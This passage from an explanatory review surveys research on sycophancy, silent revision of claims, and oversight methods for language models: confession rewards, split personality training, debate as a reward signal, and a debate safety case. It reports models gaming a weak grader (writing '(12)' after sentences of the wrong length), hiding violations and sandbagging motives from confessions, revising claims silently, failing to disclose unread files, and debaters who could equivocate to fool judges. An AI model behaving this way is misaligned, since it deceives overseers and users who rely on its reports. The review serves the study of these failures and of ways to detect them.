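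The trade-off didn't appear on questions about obscure people and things, where the same training made the same model better on both measures. But Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure best before the training, gave up more right answers on all four datasets after it. Training on both sets of pairs together was safer but still failed to improve both abilities in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that giving in and updating rely on many of the same internal components, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

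*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar drawback. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of correct suggestions on questions they had first got wrong. Models trained with the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, accepted 64.8 to 79.6 per cent. However, the user in this test admitted to being unsure of the right answer and gave no evidence for it, so a low acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that a model was too resistant to correction.

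*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already proposed training on good and bad persuasion together, with examples drawn from branching dialogues between models. Whether a developer needs more resistance or less depends on how accurate the model already is, and Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for this. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers the model abandons after an objection, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The objection changes accuracy by

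(1 − a)c − ak,

so it helps only when a is below c/(c + k). Qwen3-4B got 66 per cent of a set of questions right, then abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones. The break-even point is 76 per cent, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time and had the same two rates would lose almost 11 points. So a capable model needs a very low rate of giving in, and a developer who achieves it with blunt training may lose the corrections as well.

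These figures come from replies of up to 1,024 tokens. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the same model corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers and accuracy fell slightly. If a test cuts off the model's reasoning, a problem caused by short replies can therefore look like a lack of resistance to questioning.

Lee also pushed Qwen3-4B's internal state in the direction associated with keeping an answer, while making it respond without reasoning. The model then never abandoned a right answer (previously 6.1 per cent), but corrections fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Applying the push only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. A perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9 points. All of Lee's models were small, and the objection never contained an argument, so larger models facing real evidence may behave differently.

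Training a model to keep its earlier answer may be the wrong goal. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that ignore users' explicit corrections to stay consistent with their own earlier reasoning. The paper's training method rewards a model when its answer at the end of a conversation matches the one it gives when it receives all the information at once. A correction in the fifth message should then count as much as it would have in the first. This is a better target than never changing an answer, but it doesn't train the model to say that its answer has changed.

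### Rewarding a separate admission

OpenAI has tried to encourage models to admit faults by rewarding the admission separately from the answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model finishes its answer and then receives a message asking for a "confession". In this report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. Another model scores the report for accuracy and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

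Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model might earn more reward by being honest even if the grader is easy to fool. If a false report would get past the grader half the time, the model still does better by being honest as long as the grader would accept an honest report more than half the time. The grader is likely to accept an honest report of deliberate cheating that often, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

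In one experiment, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a grader that was bad at counting scored its answers. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long, and the grader's verdicts on the answers became less accurate. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

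OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, it would have failed to confess to more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI says most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

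Barak and colleagues report two further weaknesses of confessions in follow-up work. On a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), confessions appeared to get worse after training. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. Confessions were also often less useful than reasoning traces for detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer. Both weaknesses concern the model's reasons for answering as it did, which an overseer would also want to know when a claim changes under pressure.

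A confession in this form could easily miss a silent revision, because it covers only the latest answer. If the drug-trial model's new draft says the drug "improves markers of cardiovascular risk", the draft may follow every instruction. The model might confess that the edits weren't light, but the format doesn't require it to compare the draft with what it said before. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer people's questions honestly and still leave out what nobody thought to ask.

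An overseer could also ask the model to report any changes in its claims. The model would have to list every claim that differs from an earlier one, quote both versions, say whether its answer acknowledged the change, and name the conclusions that depended on the old claim. Such a report should be easier to grade than most confessions, since the grader can check the quotations against a transcript and look for changes that the model left out. It would not help much if the model had lost track of its own claims or, like the small models that Yang and Jia tested, usually treated its wrong answers as true.

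A drawback of the separate reward is that it does not change how the answer itself is scored. If silent revision earns the highest score, the model will keep revising silently and then report it in the confession. The overseer learns of the change, but a hospital manager who reads only the answer does not. A developer could use the confessions to penalise the revisions, but the model would then have a reason to stop confessing.

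*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two roles further by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change the answers, whereas OpenAI's method trains the same weights that produce them.

### Debate as a source of reward

Confessions rely on the model to find its own faults, whereas in debate a critic looks for them and a judge gives a verdict, which a developer could use as the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how accurate such verdicts would be. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, a form of consultancy, had no critic.

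The table shows how much debate improved the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in F1 (points) | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
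| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge verified what the critic said. When it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only five pairings. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt's wording, since a simpler prompt halved the improvement in the first row to 7.3 points.

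In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters in training because accepting a wrong answer means rewarding it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critique, at much lower cost.

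Elasky and colleagues tested the verdicts without training any model on them. Their rules prevented debaters from changing sides during a debate. If a developer trained on this format unchanged, a model that recognised a valid criticism could not concede, and could earn a reward only by defending the wrong solution well enough to fool the judge. To reward open correction, the format would need to let debaters retract a solution, and to score a retraction lower than defending a right solution but higher than being caught defending a wrong one.

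Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true before debate training could justify trusting a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, and it assumes that:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. In particular, they haven't avoided trying winning arguments in order to keep training from reinforcing them.
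- Obfuscated arguments don't win, and small errors in an argument's parts don't overturn its conclusion.
- The human judgements that training relies on have no serious systematic bias.
- Training continues during use, so that the system doesn't drift back into dishonesty.
- A small number of errors can't cause a disaster.

The researchers say that nobody can yet make a strong case along these lines, and they leave some of the places for evidence blank. They also warn that a debater could equivocate by defining a term differently in different parts of an argument, and judges who see only the smallest parts would not notice. Questioning saved copies would fix this, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the sketch, doesn't include it. Training on that protocol could therefore reward a model for the kind of shift an overseer is trying to detect.

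### What developers ask for in writing

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, own its mistakes, avoid being deliberately vague, and disagree with experts when it has good reason. The constitution's advice on persistent pressure is mainly about attempts to change Claude's values, not its factual claims.

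OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. A 2025 edition contained an explicit instruction that the model should not change its stance solely to agree with a user. The new edition relies more on the model's judgement and less on detailed rules. Changing a claim without saying so is hard to reconcile with transparency, but a grader would still need a more precise standard, such as whether the model named the claim it withdrew and dropped the conclusions that depended on it.

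The models' measured behaviour has fallen well short of the aims in these documents. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, for example, models from both companies often failed to disclose that they had left files unread. The GPT-5.6 models tested came out before the new Model Spec, so their results can't show whether it has helped. To find out, OpenAI would have to measure how often its newer models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones, and how many of those changes they declare.
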